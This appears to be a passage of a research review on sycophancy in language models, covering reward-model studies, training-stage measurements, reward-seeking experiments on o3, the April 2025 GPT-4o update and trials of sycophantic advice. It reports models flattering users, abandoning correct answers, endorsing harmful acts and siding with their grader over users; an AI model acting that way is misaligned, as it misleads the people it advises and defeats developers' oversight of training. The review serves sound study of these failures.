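The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it agreed 1% of the time, the same training with β at 10 would raise this to only 7%. If raters favoured corrections, the same training would make agreement rarer.

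A majority preference for agreement isn't enough to produce this effect. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 55% of comparisons with nine out of ten possible corrections, but loses 95% of comparisons with the tenth, which is especially clear. Its average advantage in log-odds is then 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so weak optimisation would reduce agreement, because the large loss to the clear correction outweighs the small wins over the others.

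Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by having a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt containing a false belief. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. When a separate model answered the prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several attempts made sycophancy more common on those 30% to 40% and less common on the rest. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the reward models scored correction higher on most prompts.

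Sharma and colleagues got similarly mixed results with the reward model for Claude 2. On a set of 266 misconceptions, it scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored the correction higher, but the sycophantic answer still won for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures apply to unusually persuasive answers, not ordinary ones. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose among an earlier model's answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

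### Sycophancy before preference training

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Yang and colleagues investigated this with OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters and public copies from each stage of training. The table shows scores averaged over the three models.

| | Base model | After example responses | After preference training | Finished model |
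|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Echoing opinions (50% is neutral) | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattery in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The largest rise in flattery came when developers trained the models on examples of good responses. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose echoing of opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. That stage did not use human preferences, and nobody has explained the rise.

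An intermediate training stage sharply reduced SmolLM3's rate of giving up correct answers, to 24.5%, but training on example responses then raised it to 53.4%. Neither the averages nor a comparison of only the base and finished models shows this fall and rise.

Yao and colleagues separated how strongly a model prefers its answer from how far a user's claim moves it, which together determine whether the model changes its answer. Suppose a model considers its own answer three times as likely as option B. The user suggests B, and the ratio falls to 1.125, a reduction by a factor of about 2.7. In a second model, the same suggestion lowers the ratio from 95 to 36. The relative reduction is about the same, but the second model still strongly prefers its own answer. The researchers call the logarithm of the starting ratio the gap and the reduction in that logarithm the push.

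They measured both in 13 versions of open models from five families. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Post-training made the models prefer their own answers more strongly but rarely changed which sources they gave more weight. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the base and post-trained models ranked two kinds of claim in the same order. Much of the effect came from just mentioning an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" shifted the models at least half as much as a professor's claim that the answer was B.

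When the user objected without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every post-trained model gave them up more often than its base model did. Objections were more effective when the user named an alternative answer. Post-trained models adopted a wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew when the user suggested it with the question, and on 61% to 100% when the user suggested it in reply to their answer. Most models gave up strongly preferred answers almost as readily as weakly preferred ones, which suggests that they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence. Qwen2.5 did not show this pattern, so post-training does not necessarily produce it.

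Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models often gave up correct answers. Their simulated users objected up to four times, with increasing force and sometimes with justifications and citations, and a language model graded the free-form replies. Yao and colleagues instead measured the probabilities the model assigned to lettered answer options after a single objection. Base models are not built for conversation, so either procedure may partly measure how badly they handle the format. Both studies still found that sycophancy was well established by the end of training on example responses. Preference training even reduced Tülu 3's tendency to give in to an objection.

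### Tracing it to the training text

Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They took 450 prompts in which a user states an opinion and recorded the model's internal numbers when it gave the sycophantic answer and when it gave the other one. The average difference between the two sets of numbers is a direction in the model's internal space, and adding it while the model writes should make the model more sycophantic.

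On a 100-point scale, adding the direction raised the sycophancy of SmolLM3's replies from 23 to 50 and Tülu 3's from 22 to 42. It hardly affected OLMo 3, although subtracting the direction lowered that model's score from 27 to 16. The test used only 20 prompts, and a language model scored the replies.

They then measured how strongly each training text activated this direction. Example responses and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many example responses. For each model, the four highest-scoring datasets all consisted of example responses. Many of these involved invented personas and words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly reflect a warm tone. In all three families, the answers raters preferred also scored higher than those they rejected, as the preference explanation predicts.

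This evidence does not fully rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Stronger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example responses. A small open model could therefore have learned agreeable habits that human raters had encouraged in another company's model.

A 2026 study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, cited by Yao and colleagues, found a sycophancy direction very early in OLMo 3's pretraining. A model could plausibly learn during pretraining to defer to a claim in the prompt, because in ordinary text a statement just before a question is often a good clue to the answer.

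### Pleasing the grader instead of the user

Much current reinforcement learning uses automatic graders instead of human preferences, and a model may learn to try for high scores regardless of what the user wants. This is hard to detect because doing what the user wants usually earns a high score too.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two motives by changing a model's beliefs. They trained it on invented documents that describe its grader's preferences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model taught that its grader prefers a certain way of writing loops may write them that way because it has concluded that users prefer it too. The researchers therefore also taught the model that its users or developers wanted the opposite, and measured whose preference it followed.

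They did this with copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later copies sided with the grader more often. Because the copies came from the same run, this is better evidence that reinforcement learning caused the change than a comparison of separate products would be. The result does not show how the released o3 behaves, since developers add other training. The method may also help with tests that models recognise as tests, because the conflicting beliefs come from training, not the prompt.

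The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explain why reward-seeking might spread. A trick that works in one training environment is reinforced only there, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced in every environment. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, a specialised trick can be reinforced at most 100 times and the general habit up to 1,000 times. With 100 environments, the limit for the trick falls to 10. In the toy model, even a very rare initial tendency to think about reward can become dominant if training is varied enough. The variety needed grows by a constant factor for each tenfold reduction in the starting probability. Developers use varied training to make models more generally capable, so if the toy model is right, they can't avoid the problem just by adding more kinds of task.

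### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

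OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem.

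Shapira and colleagues suggest that thumbs ratings might be especially risky because the person who judges the answer also asked the question, and someone who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. They predict that these ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings from independent people, but they have not tested this.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting it because, like the new reward, it relied on signs of user approval.

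OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already had a rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly went against it. A written rule has little effect if training rewards other behaviour and nobody checks whether the model follows the rule.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when user trials look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce small updates with their known limitations. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much adding that reward contributed to the sycophancy.

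### How often models endorse what users do

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, compared 11 models with people. The models included GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. They used three collections of prompts:

- On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more than people did on average. The human rate was 39%.
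- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers had selected posts where the forum's verdict went against the poster, so the human rate was zero by design.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

For the first and third collections, these rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 900 of the advice requests and 1,400 of the harmful statements. The 47% is therefore a share of the clear verdicts, not of all the harmful statements. The Reddit result does not have this problem, but it depends on the forum's norms. The researchers got similar results when paid volunteers judged the posts.

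These models belong to GPT-4o's generation. In 2026, Yang and colleagues found that the finished open models they tested still gave sycophantic personal advice 74% to 87% of the time, by a broader standard that also counts emotional validation and indirectness. But those models have at most 8 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

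Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered trials with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. One trial also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether it was attributed to a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight rounds.

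The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
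| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects, equivalent to a 25% rise in people's belief that they were right and a 10% fall in their willingness to repair the relationship. The 95% confidence interval for the second effect runs from −0.75 to −0.22, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot's competence and integrity more, by about 0.4 points each. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice.

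Neither a warm tone nor the supposed source of the advice significantly changed participants' judgements of the conflict. People trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much, so labelling replies as AI-generated is unlikely to protect them. Sycophantic replies may have influenced judgements because they mentioned the other person's point of view much less often.

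The main weakness is that the trials lacked a comparison group given neutral advice or no advice. The critical replies disapproved of the user's conduct, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often read it as approval. The trials also measured intentions right after one conversation, not what people later did. In the live chats, the chatbot was given only the user's side of a real conflict, so a greater willingness to apologise wasn't always better.

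Longer use could have larger effects. United Nations University describes a mathematical model from February 2026, by Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues, in which a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational person into delusion. The model doesn't show how often this happens. Yang and colleagues mention lawsuits against OpenAI over a suicide and a murder-suicide that reports have linked to sycophancy. These cases show how serious the harm might be, but not how common it is or what would have happened without the chatbot.

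### Remedies and the opposite error

Wei and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with extra training examples. Each example paired a simple claim, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, with the opinion of an invented professor who agreed or disagreed at random. The correct answer depended only on the claim. They removed claims that the model could not judge without the professor's opinion, because training on these might have taught it to answer at random. Training the largest model on the examples took six hours on 512 chips.

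Afterwards the models echoed opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often, and all but the smallest rejected false sums almost every time, whatever the user said. The smallest model began to accept every false sum. Instruction training had made that model echo opinions 26.0% more often, a much larger change than any of these reductions. The training prompts had nearly the same format as the tests, so these results don't show that the models would resist flattery or pressure in an ordinary conversation.

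Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, λ = 0.20 would exactly cancel the advantage of agreement and leave the model no more sycophantic than it was before training. They proved that this penalty changes the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible, but they have not trained a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), whom they cite, reduced sycophancy by using a similar penalty to choose among several answers. To use the penalty, developers would need a reliable way to tell when a belief is false and when an answer implicitly endorses it.

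Any remedy can also go too far. A user who objects is sometimes right, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its mind. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the user objects to every answer:

| How the model responds to objections | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|
| Never changes an answer | 80 |
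| Gives up half of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones | 50 |
| Gives up a tenth of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones | 82 |

The last model is the most accurate, but a test that counts only how often a model abandons correct answers would rank the stubborn one first. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made models hold on more firmly to both right and wrong answers. Wei's training examples risk the same result because they teach a model to give a professor's opinion no weight as evidence. A better test would include correct objections and measure whether the model responds to the user's reasons.

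### Where the three kinds of evidence disagree

OpenAI attributes much of GPT-4o's sycophancy to a change in the rewards, while Yang and colleagues found that preference training added little sycophancy to small open models. Both can be true, because a badly chosen reward can make an already sycophantic model much worse. The small models also learned directly from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including ratings from its own users. The laboratory results therefore show where sycophancy starts in small open models, but they don't establish what happened to GPT-4o.

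Evidence also conflicts on whether people like sycophancy. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, people who did not hold a misconception themselves usually preferred a helpful correction of it to a sycophantic answer. In the trials by Cheng and colleagues, participants who received advice about their own conduct, real or imagined, rated sycophantic advice more highly. ChatGPT's users seemed to like the new GPT-4o in a small trial, but feedback after the full release helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw it within days. Approval may therefore depend on whether raters have a personal stake and how long they have used the model. A developer could test this by randomly assigning users to a more or less sycophantic version for several months, then comparing their first ratings with their later ones and with independent judgements of the advice.
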